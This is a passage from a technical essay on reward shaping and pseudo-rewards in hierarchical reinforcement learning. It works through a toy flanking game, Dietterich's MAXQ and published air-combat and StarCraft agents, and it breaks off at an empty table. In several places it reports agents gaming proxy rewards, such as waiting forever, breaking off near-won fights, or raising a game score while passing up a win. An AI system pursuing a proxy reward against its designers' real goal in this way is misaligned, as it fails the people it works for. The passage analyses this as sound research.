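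The advantage was larger with rougher rewards. Twelve graduate students wrote rewards for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet, and two gave the distance term the wrong sign, which rewarded the arm for moving away. Standard training on the students' rewards scored 0.44 and the constrained method scored 0.94, where 1 is the score of standard training with the expert reward. The constrained method did significantly better on nine of the twelve rewards.

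Lee and colleagues report that potential-based shaping scored zero on the same scale, no better than acting at random. But they used each student's reward directly as the potential, and a reward that includes penalties for actions is a poor estimate of how promising a state is. The result is therefore weak evidence against potentials designed for the purpose.

The small game shows why the choice of reference matters. With a bonus of 0.02, a policy trained only on the bonus waits in Flank forever and never wins. If that policy is the reference, the main policy can wait too and still satisfy the constraint. If α starts above 3, an assault, worth (1 + α) × 0.5, is better than waiting. The unit then assaults and outperforms the reference, so α falls until waiting is better again. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to reach the best policy.

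Chen and colleagues compare the unit with a reference policy. If that policy wins half its matches, a stalled unit falls short of it, so α rises until the unit assaults. This works only if the reference policy has learned to win, because otherwise its true return is zero and the unit can keep waiting. When Lee and colleagues tried this kind of reference on robot tasks, performance dropped markedly, sometimes below that of training on the shaped reward alone.

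## Sub-policies that reach their subgoal and lose the game

A subgoal reward can also make an agent lose matches without making it wait or loop. A two-level agent can lose even when each sub-policy does its own task as well as possible and the selector uses the sub-policies as well as possible, because the best way to do one task can leave the unit badly placed for the next.

### A fast route and a covert route

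In the small game, every arrival in Flank has so far been equally good. Suppose instead that two routes lead there from Near. The fast route takes 5 steps in view of the enemy, and an assault from Flank then wins with probability 0.2. The covert route takes 10 steps, and the assault then wins with probability 0.8. The *flank* sub-policy gets a reward of 1 for reaching Flank, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step.

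| Route from Near | Value of the arrival reward | Chance that the assault wins | Value for winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 5 steps | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Covert, 10 steps | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The sub-policy learns the fast route because hiding would reduce its own reward by 0.05, even though failing to hide reduces the agent's expected return from winning by more than 0.5.

The selector cannot make up the difference. In Near it can call *flank*, which always takes the fast route. In Flank it can call *attack*, which wins one match in five, or *wait*, which only delays the assault. The highest value it can reach is 0.19. If it could also order a frontal assault from Near, and that assault won 60 per cent of the time, it should stop flanking, and its value would rise to 0.6. Switching is sensible when the flanking sub-policy is bad, but 0.6 is still below 0.72, and a designer looking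 at the selector's choices might conclude that flanking doesn't work in this game.

Training *flank* slightly increases its arrival reward but makes the agent win less often. If an untrained sub-policy chose its route by coin toss, it would earn an average arrival reward of 0.93 and the agent would win half its matches. After training, the arrival reward is 0.95 and the win rate is 20 per cent. Despite this drift, the usual statistics for a sub-policy, such as how often and how quickly it reaches its subgoal, would look excellent.

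### Subtasks in MAXQ

In the simplest form of the options framework, the designer writes each sub-policy in full and the agent learns only when to use it. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, describes a framework in which the agent learns the sub-policies too. The designer defines each subtask by three things:

- a termination condition, which divides the states into those where the subtask is still running and those where it is over
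- the actions it may use, which can be single moves or other subtasks
- a pseudo-reward for each state in which it can end, which expresses how desirable that ending is.

A sub-policy learns from the game's reward plus a pseudo-reward. For *flank*, each action is a single move, and the subtask ends when the agent reaches Flank, which earns a pseudo-reward of 1.

MAXQ then splits the value of each choice into two parts. If task i calls subtask a in state s, the value is

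Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

where V(a, s) is the reward expected while a runs, and C(i, s, a), the completion function, is the discounted reward expected from the rest of task i after a has ended. Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid that has to fetch a passenger and deliver them. Each action costs 1 and a delivery earns 20. Suppose the taxi is one square from the passenger. Fetching them takes a move and a pick-up, so V is −2. Delivering them takes another eight actions, so C is 20 − 8 = 12, and the choice to fetch the passenger is worth 10.

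The small game itself rewards only winning, so V for *flank* is 0 and C is 0.19. If the pseudo-reward were included, the selector would value flanking at 0.95 + 0.19 = 1.14 and prefer it to the frontal assault, which is worth 0.6. Dietterich calls this "contamination" and prevents it by having each subtask learn two completion functions. The sub-policy chooses its moves with the one that includes the pseudo-reward, and the task above it uses the one that does not. The selector then has an accurate value for each sub-policy, but *flank* still takes the fast route.

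### Two meanings of "optimal"

A policy is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the most reward on the whole task of any policy the hierarchy allows. In the small game, the agent that takes the fast route is recursively optimal and has a value of 0.19. The hierarchically optimal agent takes the covert route and has a value of 0.72. The hierarchy allows the covert route, since *flank* can make all the moves the route requires.

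More training will not close this gap. Dietterich proved that the MAXQ learning algorithm converges with probability 1 to a recursively optimal policy if it explores enough and its learning rates shrink suitably. Longer training therefore makes the agent more likely to take the fast route.

In the options framework, a selector that learns over fixed sub-policies converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, which is the best policy that can be built from those sub-policies. If the fixed *flank* takes the fast route, that policy has a value of 0.19. Giving the selector single moves as well would let it find the covert route by itself, but it would then face the long task that the hierarchy was supposed to shorten. Dietterich notes that the options may even slow it down.

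Dietterich uses a robot example to show that the best policy for a subtask can be suboptimal for the whole task. The robot has to leave one room by either of two doors and reach a goal in the next. Each move has a reward of −1. The subtask of leaving the room has a pseudo-reward of 0 at both doors, so the robot takes the nearer one. From some squares that is the lower door, although the goal is six moves from there and only two from the upper door. Setting the pseudo-rewards to −6 at the lower door and −2 at the upper door makes the recursively optimal policy optimal for the whole task.

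According to Dietterich, earlier researchers missed the problem because their subtasks had only one end state. The subtasks in the original small game also had only one. In the new version, *flank* can end with the unit seen or unseen, and a reward for "reaching Flank" is the same in both cases.

Ties can be just as damaging. Dietterich usually gives every successful ending a pseudo-reward of 0 and every other ending a large penalty, such as −100. In the small game, where moves carry no penalty, this would make the two routes equally good for *flank*. Dietterich points out in *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that recursively optimal policies can differ in value depending on how the learner breaks ties. Here, the order in which the designer listed the moves could determine whether the agent wins 20 or 80 per cent of its matches.

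A badly chosen termination condition can even cause a stall between two sub-policies. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the designer ends the second room's subtask when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back into the first room, whose subtask sends it out again. This loop repeats forever, with both subtasks succeeding every time. Dietterich fixed this by counting only the goal as success in the second room, but warns that such mistakes are hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

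### Why designers accept the weaker standard

A recursively optimal sub-policy does not depend on what comes after it, so it can ignore much of the state and the agent can reuse it in several places. The taxi can drive to a given square the same way whether or not it is carrying a passenger. With this kind of simplification, MAXQ stores 632 values for the taxi task. It needs 14,000 without the simplification, while an ordinary learner without a hierarchy needs 3,000.

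Simplifying the states also speeds up learning. In a noisy version of the task, Dietterich found that MAXQ with simplified states reached the best hierarchical performance after about 40,000 actions. The ordinary learner took about twice as long to reach that level, and MAXQ without the simplification was slower still. With more training, the ordinary learner did better than any strictly hierarchical policy could.

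Other methods, such as Parr and Russell's HAMQ, aim for hierarchical optimality by letting information about later rewards affect the choices made inside each subtask. In the two-room example, the robot's choice of door would then depend on where the goal is, so the subtask of leaving the room would have to include the goal's location in its state. In general, each subtask may need the full state, which removes the benefit of using a smaller one. The larger state seems worthwhile in the small game, since *flank* has to track only one more fact, whether the enemy has seen the unit. In a large strategy game, many facts could matter to the next stage.

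### What shaping preserves inside a sub-policy

Potential-based shaping leaves the mismatch in place because it preserves the best policy for whatever reward it is added to, and inside *flank* that is the reward for arriving. If the designer gives *flank* its own potential, with 0.4 for Near and, as the rule requires, zero where the subtask ends, the shaped value of the fast route is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 and that of the covert route is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. The fast route is still better by 0.05, so a well-chosen potential would help the sub-policy learn the wrong route sooner. Even a potential that is high on every hidden square would leave the 0.05 difference unchanged, because those potentials cancel before the unit arrives.

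The designer can therefore follow the shaping rule exactly at every level and still get an agent that loses four matches in five. The fault is in the arrival reward, so checking the shaping code, which is correct, won't reveal it.

Gao and Toni (2015), in *Potential Based Reward Shaping for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, added shaping to MAXQ-0, the version of MAXQ in which all pseudo-rewards are zero. They proved that the combined algorithm converges under certain conditions. In their experiments, it did significantly better than plain MAXQ-0 when the designer's advice was good, and it could still converge when the advice was misleading. Okudo and Yamada cite the work as showing that shaping leaves the policy unchanged in MAXQ. That policy is the recursively optimal one that MAXQ-0 finds without shaping, so shaping doesn't correct subtasks that fit together badly.

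Some care is needed to get even this much, because a potential designed for the whole match does not cancel within a subtask. The sub-policy's return stops at the hand-over to *attack*, when the potential is not yet zero. Over N steps from Near, the shaping rewards add up to

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(Near)

where s_N is the state in which *flank* ends. Over the whole match the first term cancels against later rewards, but *flank* never receives those. The same kind of leftover caused trouble at time-outs. Here it acts as an extra pseudo-reward, and its effect depends on the potential. With 0.7 for Flank however the unit arrives, the leftover is worth 0.67 on the fast route and 0.63 on the covert one, so it favours the fast route. With 0.2 for a unit that the enemy has seen and 0.8 for one that it has not, the leftovers are 0.19 and 0.72. These are exactly the values for winning, and the sub-policy would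 learn the covert route.

### Rewarding the way the unit arrives

The most direct fix is to make the pseudo-reward depend on whether the enemy saw the unit on its way to Flank, which the state then has to record. The covert route is five steps longer, so discounting makes its reward about 5 per cent smaller. The sub-policy will therefore take the covert route if being seen lowers the pseudo-reward by more than that. Pseudo-rewards of 1 for arriving unseen and 0.9 for arriving seen would be enough.

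Rough pseudo-rewards are enough in this example because one route is much better than the other. Against a weaker enemy, who loses 78 per cent of assaults even after seeing the unit, the fast route would be worth 0.74 and the covert one still 0.72. The same pseudo-rewards would then send the unit along the longer, covert route, which is the wrong choice if the designer cares about discounted return. In general, as Dietterich says, choosing pseudo-rewards correctly amounts to guessing the value, under the best policy, of every state in which the subtask can end. A designer who could do that would also have had an excellent potential function for the whole game.

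If there are only a few plausible guesses for the pseudo-rewards, Dietterich suggests defining a separate subtask for each, identical in every other respect, and letting the agent learn which to use. With one *flank* that rewards speed and another that rewards staying hidden, the selector would compare 0.19 with 0.72 and choose the second. The selector can recover the loss only if the designer has given it a better sub-policy to choose, which here means realising in advance that visibility matters. Each version also takes extra training. Parr devised a systematic way to generate the pseudo-rewards that can get as close to the hierarchical optimum as desired, but Dietterich describes it as quite inefficient because it requires solving a series of large optimisation problems.

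The selector can also control more of the route. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and Saenko, 2018) describes agents whose upper level can choose any state as the next subgoal and learns from the task reward which choices work. The lower level gets a reward of 1 for reaching the chosen state within a limited number of moves. In the small game, such a selector could lead the unit along the covert route by naming one hidden square after another as waypoints, and the lower level would still hurry, but only from each waypoint to the next.

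Levy and colleagues tested a simple version on a row of nine squares. Agents with two extra levels came close to a 100 per cent success rate in 3 episodes, while an agent without a hierarchy took 8. That task had only one sensible route, so the result shows faster learning, but not that the upper level would learn to avoid a tempting but exposed route. Waypoints also give the selector many more choices to learn about.

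### Passing the next stage's value down

The agent can compute the pseudo-rewards from what happens after the subtask ends, instead of guessing them. Dietterich credits the idea to Dean and Lin. Their method starts with a guess for each end state, then finds the best policy for every subtask and for the task above. The resulting values replace the guesses, and the process repeats. In the small game, an initial guess of 1 for both seen and unseen arrivals makes *flank* take the fast route. The next stage is then worth 0.2 if the enemy has seen the unit and 0.8 if it has not. With these values as pseudo-rewards, *flank* switches to the covert route in the second round.

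Dean and Lin proved that their method converges to a hierarchically optimal policy. But the agent has to solve all the subtasks repeatedly, which is not always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy.

Dietterich proposes doing the same thing during ordinary learning. Each time a subtask ends, the learner sets the pseudo-reward for that end state to its current estimate of what the state is worth to the task above. Dietterich reports no experiment with this proposal, and it could fail in two ways in the small game. First, if the unit always takes the fast route, the learner cannot learn what an unseen arrival is worth, so *flank* has to try the other route sometimes. Second, if *flank* does not record whether the unit was seen, the learner can only store an average over seen and unseen arrivals. If nine in ten arrivals are seen, that average is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 =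 0.26 for either route, and the sub-policy again prefers the shorter one.

Designers can detect that second failure. Dietterich recommends checking how much the value to the parent task varies among situations that a subtask treats as identical. If the same "arrival in Flank" were worth 0.2 in one situation and 0.8 in another, the designer would know that the subtask is ignoring something important. A designer could run this check on any two-level agent, as long as they log the full state at each hand-over and whether the match was won.

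One can also keep the subgoals and drop the separate rewards. Cipollone and colleagues solve a simplified model of the task and use the solution to shape the rewards of a learner that works on the full task. If the simplified model ignores visibility, it will guide the learner poorly on the two routes. The learner's final policy still comes from the true reward, so the error slows training but need not make the agent lose matches. Okudo and Yamada likewise use one potential for the whole task, based on the number of subgoals reached, partly because designing a potential for every level is laborious. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) summarises a comparison in which shaping based on a step-by-step plan did better in large environments, while shaping based on a simplified model did better when several agents had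 conflicting goals.

### Interrupting a sub-policy

Dietterich improves a finished hierarchy by no longer letting sub-policies run to the end, a method he calls non-hierarchical execution. After every move, the agent searches all the paths through the hierarchy again and makes the first move of the best one. If the learned values are correct, the resulting policy is never worse than the original.

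Choosing a subtask again after every move works well when circumstances change partway through a subtask. In the noisy taxi task, the passenger has a 30 per cent chance of changing destination just after the taxi sets off. A taxi that has to finish each subtask responds slowly, whereas one that chose again after every move reached optimal performance. In a ten-by-ten maze with landmarks as subgoals, choosing again saved about one move per trip, though an ordinary learner eventually found routes about one move shorter than that.

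The agent needs good value estimates in states where it would normally never make a high-level choice. Dietterich warns that the results are "quite bad" if the designer trains the agent in the usual way and only then allows interruptions. In the taxi experiment, sub-policies could at first run for 500 moves without interruption, and this limit fell by 10 each trial until it reached one move. Performance dropped as the limit fell and then recovered quickly.

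None of this helps the unit in Near. Inside *flank*, the search compares moves by the reward they bring before the subtask ends, so the outcome of the assault doesn't affect the choice. The selector could interrupt *flank* at any point, but it has no other sub-policy that follows the covert route.

Dietterich also describes a version that looks one move ahead and compares the resulting states by their value for the whole task, which requires a model of how the game responds to each move. If the original policy is not optimal, this version is certain to improve it in at least one state, but the unit may never visit that state. Suppose the unit can turn back on the covert route. After two steps, Flank is eight steps away if the unit continues and seven if it turns back and takes the fast route, so *flank* turns back. After three steps, the covert route is shorter and the position is worth about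 0.75. A unit that looks one move ahead from the second step will therefore continue. From Near, however, it can look only as far as the first step, where *flank* would still turn back, so it still takes the fast route. Repeating the improvement would extend the better choice back to Near, but Dietterich notes that the process cannot be repeated, because the improved policy will probably no longer fit the hierarchy.

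## Training sub-policies first and freezing them

Designers of two-level combat agents usually train the sub-policies before the selector. They train each sub-policy on its own reward, in episodes that begin in the situations where it should act. They then freeze its parameters and train the selector to choose among the frozen sub-policies. In the small game, they would train *approach*, *flank* and *attack* separately and freeze all three before starting to train the selector.

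The sub-policies come first because a selector learns from the results of its earlier choices, and those results go out of date when a sub-policy changes. Suppose *flank* is still learning and currently takes the covert route, so calling it is worth 0.72. It then learns that the fast route brings its arrival reward sooner, and the value of calling it drops to 0.19. The selector will keep calling it until enough new matches have corrected the old estimate. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* gives this problem, known as non-stationarity, as a reason for freezing. Freezing also saves computing time. Pope and colleagues needed up to a month to train a sub-policy but only up to a week to train a selector, so they could try a new selector much sooner by reusing the sub-policies they already had.

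### What freezing makes permanent

A selector can only choose among the skills it has. If the designer freezes *flank* when it takes the fast route, the agent stays recursively optimal and never learns the covert route.

A frozen sub-policy also can't learn to handle situations that were missing from its training. If *attack* was always trained with the unit starting unseen, it has had no training against an alert enemy, yet the fast route leaves the unit facing one. A sub-policy that was still learning could adjust, but a frozen one keeps whatever behaviour its training happened to produce, and the selector can only call it less often.

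Freezing a sub-policy also makes any drift in its reward permanent. If a designer picks the version of *flank* with the highest arrival reward, they freeze the one that is worst for winning. Keeping the saved version that wins most would be safer, but *flank* needs the rest of the agent to win a match, and the rest may not exist yet.

### The AlphaDogfight agent

The agent that Lockheed Martin entered in the AlphaDogfight Trials avoided that last difficulty. In this contest, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, two simulated F-16s fought for up to 300 seconds. An aircraft damaged its opponent by pointing its nose almost exactly at it from 500 to 3,000 feet away, with more damage at closer range. It won if the opponent's health reached zero or the opponent flew below 1,000 feet, and a time-out was a draw.

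The contest software rewarded only damage, which an untrained agent rarely inflicts. Pope and colleagues therefore wrote a denser reward for each of three sub-policies.

| Sub-policy | Rewarded for | Penalised for | Practice starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control zone | Sitting behind the opponent and pointing at it, closing in from behind, having it in the gun's aim | Allowing the opponent to do the same, flying too low, getting too close from behind | Half random, half with one aircraft in the other's gun zone |
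| Aggressive shooter | Having the opponent in the gun's aim, with more reward at closer range | Pointing away from the opponent, being in its aim (more at closer range), flying too low | All with one aircraft in the other's gun zone |
| Conservative shooter | Having the opponent in the gun's aim, with the same reward at most ranges | Pointing away from the opponent, being in its aim, flying too low | All with one aircraft in the other's gun zone |

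None of these rewards is potential-based or includes a term for winning, so they seem likely to cause a stall. The agent probably avoided one because each sub-policy could fight a whole match by itself. Pope and colleagues could therefore track wins and losses for each sub-policy before freezing it, and they revised the rewards after experts, including a former pilot, had watched recorded fights. Hand-overs were also less risky than in the small game, because whichever sub-policy took control could continue the fight. The agent's success is thus weaker evidence for freezing controllers that can do only one stage of a task.

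The largest terms in the selector's own reward were 5 per step for having the opponent in the gun's aim and −5 for being in the opponent's aim. The designers chose these terms to resemble the contest's damage rule, so that the selector would learn the behavior that the contest scored. Because the gun terms alone are sparse, they added a smaller penalty, of at most 1 per step, for pointing away from the opponent. They also penalized flying low, because switching between sub-policies could bring the aircraft down too far even though each one had already learned to avoid the ground.

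The team built a series of these agents and tested each in 300 matches, 100 against each of three opponents. Three of the agents are useful for comparing selector rewards.

| Agent | Selector's reward | Wins | Draws | Losses | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9b, the one submitted | Gun, angle and altitude terms | 191 | 52 | 57 | 134 |
| 10 | Gun terms only | 150 | 91 | 59 | 91 |
| 11b | Gun, angle and altitude terms | 184 | 58 | 58 | 126 |

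Agent 10 had the reward closest to the scoring rule and did worst. It lost only slightly more often than the others, but it drew many more matches and won fewer. The likely reason is that the angle penalty, missing from Agent 10's reward, discourages staying out of the fight. With the gun terms alone, a match in which nobody gets a shot has a return of zero, and the selector has little to guide it towards anything better.

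However, other differences in training make this comparison less reliable. Agent 10's control-zone sub-policy had trained for four weeks and agent 9b's for three. Agent 11b used the same sub-policies as agent 10, but more of its practice matches began in positions like those in the contest and the test matches. Pope and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and other changes noticeably affected the totals. One more day of selector training raised the total from 116 for agent 9a to 134 for agent 9b, and rounding the selector's inputs and outputs coincided with a drop from 111 to 98 between two earlier agents. A gap of 35 or 43 is larger than these differences, but it comes from one run of each design. The team also picked agent 9b because it scored highest in this test, so its 134 probably slightly overstates its performance.

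The test does support the selector. Agent 9b beat two of its three opponents, the conservative shooter playing alone by 62 wins to 26 and the aggressive shooter playing alone by 65 to 16. The quality of the frozen sub-policies also mattered. Two early agents differed only in how long the control-zone sub-policy had trained, and the total rose from 56 with one week of training to 77 with two.

### A gun reward that differed from the damage rule

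The agent beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0 and finished second in the contest. In the final it scored 7 per cent more shots than the winner, but from farther away, so each did less damage. It also tended to break off its attack inside 800 feet, while the winner kept attacking.

Pope and colleagues concede that they "inadvertently trained" their agent "to allow giving away near victories", and they suspect their training set-up. Practice encounters for the two shooters sometimes ended after a single step, so the team gave both aircraft ten times the normal health to collect more experience of shooting. Sub-policies trained this way may have learned to value a good position for the next exchange, even though the first exchange often decided a real match. In addition, no policy at either level could observe the opponent's health.

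The published reward formula suggests a further cause, which the paper does not discuss. The selector's gun reward is almost flat between about 1,200 and 2,700 feet, although a shot from 1,200 feet does six times the damage of one from 2,700. Below 1,000 feet the reward fades out, where the contest's damage rule gives the most damage. If two aircraft point at each other from 800 feet, the selector earns about 0.09 per step for hitting the opponent and loses about 5 for being hit. The three sub-policies' gun rewards have the same cut-off. Breaking off at 800 feet and taking more shots from long range is roughly what one would expect from an agent that had learned these rewards well. If this is right, the selector could not have corrected the fault, because its own reward contained it.

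### A commander rewarded for kills

*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to teams of aircraft. The researchers train each of three sub-policies (engage, attack and defend) in one-on-one fights against increasingly difficult opponents. They then freeze the sub-policies and train a selector, the "commander", in three-on-three fights. The commander assigns each aircraft one sub-policy for up to 15 steps at a time.

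All three sub-policies lose 5 for crashing or being destroyed and 0.1 for every shot. Beyond that, their rewards differ:

- *Engage* earns up to 0.05 per step for its position behind the enemy and nothing for a kill.
- *Attack* earns between 1 and 10 for a kill, with the most for a kill from directly behind, and up to 0.05 per step for a slightly looser measure of position.
- *Defend* earns the change in its distance from the enemy, as a fraction of the map's size.

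*Engage* maximizes this reward by holding a perfect position and never firing. An agent with a single policy would get stuck doing this, but here it does no harm as long as the commander switches to *attack* in time. The commander has an incentive to switch because it gets no reward for position, only 1 to 5 for each kill and −5 for each aircraft lost.

The reward for *attack* is riskier. With a discount factor of 0.995, earning 0.05 per step is worth 0.05 / 0.005 = 10 if the aircraft can hold its position forever, though Selmonaj and colleagues do not make this calculation. That equals the reward for the best possible kill. Since a kill also takes at least one shot, which lowers the return, holding would be very slightly better than the best kill and clearly better than one from a poorer angle that earned, say, 6.

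Two things may have prevented a stall. Training episodes end, and holding a perfect position for the last 200 steps earns only about 6.3, so an aircraft that never fires gives up a good deal of reward, though it could still do well by waiting and firing late. The enemy also moves, which makes a perfect position hard to keep, and the position reward falls by about 40 per cent at 10 degrees off the ideal angle behind the enemy. When the final version of *attack* fought its predecessor, 21 per cent of the F-16 fights and 25 per cent of the A-4 fights were draws. Some of those could have been stalls, but the published results do not show how they ended.

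The *defend* reward leaves out the discount factor, which creates a bonus for staying far away. The bonus is at most 0.005 per step, or 1 if the aircraft stays at the greatest distance forever. It is harmless because the sub-policy's whole purpose is to keep away.

A team wins by destroying every opposing aircraft, but the commander's reward doesn't exactly match this condition. If a team of three wins with three head-on kills and loses two aircraft, the commander's rewards add up to 3 − 10 = −7. If nobody fires, they add up to 0. The commander could therefore learn to prefer a draw to a win with heavy losses.

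In practice, it won most of its matches.

| Fight | Two-level agent: wins | Two-level agent: losses | Single-level agent: wins | Single-level agent: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | 90% | 7% | 0% | 98% |
| 5 against 5 | 87% | 9% | 0% | 95% |
| 10 against 10 | 83% | 11% | 0% | 94% |

These are strong results for sub-policies that had only trained one-on-one. But the single-level agent also trained without the graded opponents, facing strong ones from the start, so its failure may have little to do with the lack of a hierarchy. Selmonaj and colleagues chose not to test the components separately. They also made the test matches ten times as long as the training matches, because the larger battles otherwise ended mostly in draws. The commander did finish its fights, but they often took longer than a training match. The researchers list the fixed sub-policies as a limitation, since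 these may not adapt to new situations.

### Testing a reward before freezing

The same group did test some rewards separately in an earlier system, described in Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Aircraft move in two dimensions, and the commander chooses between frozen *fight* and *escape* sub-policies. The basic *escape* reward contains only penalties, such as −2 for being destroyed and −5 for leaving the map. The researchers tried adding 0.1 for every step spent more than 13 kilometres from the enemy and subtracting 0.1 for every step within 6 kilometres. In another version, the aircraft also had to fly fast to earn the bonus.

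Aircraft trained on the penalties alone survived longest. Those with the speed condition lost the most, partly because they flew off the map more often. The researchers explain that an aircraft could collect enough bonuses to keep a positive total even if the enemy then destroyed it. Twenty steps at long range were enough to cancel the penalty of 2, and an episode lasted up to 300 steps. Because the researchers measured survival instead of reward, they noticed the problem while they could still choose the better version. Freezing the other version would have given the commander a less effective *escape* option.

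They also tested a shaping reward that gave the commander 0.1 for a sensible choice, such as ordering an attack when an aircraft was close behind an enemy, and deducted 0.1 for ordering an attack on a target that no longer existed. The win rate rose in six of eight versions of the commander, by 0.6 to 7.8 percentage points, and fell in the other two, by 0.9 and 1.5 points. With 1,000 test matches per version, changes of about a point could be chance. The largest gain, from 55.9 to 63.7 per cent, was in the version that won most often.

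When its side outnumbered the enemy, the frozen *fight* sub-policy sometimes made its aircraft flee, in some cases off the map. The commander could therefore order an attack and the aircraft would retreat. The paper on the two-dimensional system counts this as a failure and suggests that the sub-policy, which trained in two-against-two fights, had too little practice in uneven ones.

### Skills that did well in practice and badly in the game

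*Mastering the Digital Art of War*, the thesis on wargaming agents, reports a much less successful hierarchy with three levels. Commanders assign large areas of a hexagonal board to managers, managers assign smaller areas to operators, and operators move the units. Each level has a menu of 7 to 12 behaviours. Some are scripted, and others were learned from their own rewards, such as rewards for occupying cities or destroying enemy units. The selectors, which are not reinforcement learners, use neural networks to predict the final score for every behaviour on their level's menu and pick the one with the highest prediction.

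In his thesis, Scotty Black trained the hierarchy from the bottom up, freezing each level before starting the next. To save time, he trained the managers over a single scripted operator, Pass-Agg, although in the finished hierarchy they would command operators with eleven behaviours. He then compared several combinations over 10,000 games each.

| Commander | Manager | Operator | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
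| None | None | Pass-Agg script | 94.5 |
| Script | Script | Pass-Agg script | −151.7 |
| Script | Chosen from menu | Pass-Agg script | −277.8 |
| Script | Script | Chosen from menu | −920.8 |
| Script | Chosen from menu | Chosen from menu | −915.6 |
| Chosen from menu | Chosen from menu | Chosen from menu | −948.6 |

The full hierarchy lost to the simple script by more than 1,000 points. The main problem must be in the operator level, rather than in the managers having trained with a different operator. Restoring the operator they had trained with raises the score from −915.6 to −277.8, but the same change helps even more, from −920.8 to −151.7, when the manager is a script that never trained with any operator.

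The operators were trained on boards of five by five hexagons, each treated as a complete game, but the final games used boards of twenty by twenty. On the small boards, a learned behaviour called RL-Boron did best, averaging 144.5 points to Pass-Agg's 113.3. On the large board, a hierarchy that used RL-Boron for its operators averaged −1,699.3, so choosing the sub-policy with the best small-board score would have given the worst result in the comparison.

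Black suggests several explanations, including practice games that did not represent the real ones, conflicts between the levels, and settings that he had tuned for each component but not for the whole. The predictions were also less accurate at higher levels, accounting for about 90 per cent or more of the variation in final scores at the operator level but only 50 to 68 per cent at the commander level. The all-script hierarchy scored below Pass-Agg alone, so dividing the board into areas seems to have lowered scores somewhat even without learning.

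### Letting the sub-policies keep learning

One alternative is to train on the subtasks in order without freezing anything. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft II with Human Expertise in Subgoals Selection* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) used this method in small training games based on the strategy game StarCraft II. To produce soldiers called marines, a player must first build supply depots and then barracks. The agent practised each step with its own reward, carried its network over to the next step, and finally played the whole task. It moved on when its average reward passed a threshold or it had used up its share of the training samples.

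The second condition mattered. The best of five agents averaged 6.7 in the final task and the worst 0.1. The worst had never properly learned to build barracks, so it could not produce marines even if it knew how. Xu and colleagues had a separate learning curve for each step, so they could see where training had failed. Their best agent did better than an earlier one without subgoals, which averaged 3 after more than 100 times as much training. But it scored far below a human expert (133) and a more heavily trained agent without these subgoals (123).

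A network that keeps training can also forget what it learned earlier, which freezing a sub-policy prevents. To guard against forgetting in a second game, about collecting minerals and gas, the researchers brought back the reward for minerals in the last stage. That agent scored only 478.5 points, against 3,978 for the earlier agent. The researchers attributed the low score partly to the difference in reward sizes, since collecting could earn thousands of points and building a refinery fewer than a hundred.

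The other option is to train the selector and the sub-policies together. This helps only if the sub-policies receive some of the reward for winning. Suppose *flank* receives a share w of the win reward on top of its arrival reward. Taking the covert route lowers its arrival reward by about 0.05 and adds about 0.53w in win reward, so w = 0.1 is enough to switch it to that route.

Even then, the two levels can interfere with each other. While *flank* still takes the fast route, a selector that can also order a frontal assault, worth 0.6, will soon stop calling *flank*. The sub-policy then gets no more training and never finds the covert route, worth 0.72. Holding the selector fixed for a while, so that it keeps calling *flank*, would give the sub-policy time to find the covert route.

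Pang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*, tried both schedules in full matches of StarCraft II. Every eight seconds, their selector chose between a sub-policy that ran the base and one that fought. The selector and both sub-policies received the same reward at the end of the match, for the result and for finishing quickly. The sub-policies also received rewards during the match, which in the best version were based on the numbers of units and buildings. The selector received whatever its chosen sub-policy earned, which is the "contamination" that Dietterich's MAXQ prevents.

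Updating all the networks at once worked against easy opponents but was sometimes unstable against hard ones. Each network learns as if the others were a fixed part of its environment, even though they are changing too. Updating the selector and the sub-policies in turn gave steadier progress but needed more matches. In one experiment, an agent that had stopped improving under simultaneous updates improved quickly once the researchers switched it to alternating ones. Smaller updates also reduced the instability, but they slowed learning and sometimes stopped it altogether.

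The best agent won 93 of 100 matches against the hardest built-in opponent that did not cheat. A single policy with the same simplified set of actions did almost as well as the two-level agent against weak opponents but significantly worse against this one. An agent rewarded only for the match result did as well against weak opponents as one also rewarded during the match, but relatively poorly against the strongest. An agent trained on the game's built-in score sometimes passed up the chance to attack the enemy base while it raised its score.

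Training the sub-policies together did not teach every missing skill. A player wins by destroying all the enemy's buildings, and the learned fighting sub-policy sometimes left a few hidden ones standing. An agent using this sub-policy won only 66 of 100 matches against the same opponent, and it tied many matches against several weaker ones. The agent that won 93 could also order its army to attack a fixed list of places where buildings were likely to be, an option the designers had added by hand.

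Pang and colleagues also reversed the usual order by first training the selector and the base sub-policy alongside a simple scripted attack. They then replaced the script with an untrained fighting network and updated only that network. A sub-policy trained this way practises in the situations that the rest of the agent creates, and its reward includes the result of the match. Against a weak opponent, this approach was faster than training all the networks from scratch.

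## Shaped rewards against winning in strategy games

Every match in a strategy game has a known result, so designers can check directly whether a shaped reward leads to wins. *Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) does this in μRTS, a small real-time strategy game. Each player gathers resources, builds workers, barracks and combat units, and tries to destroy the other side. The paper sets three tasks, each with a sparse true reward and a denser shaped one.

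| Task | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
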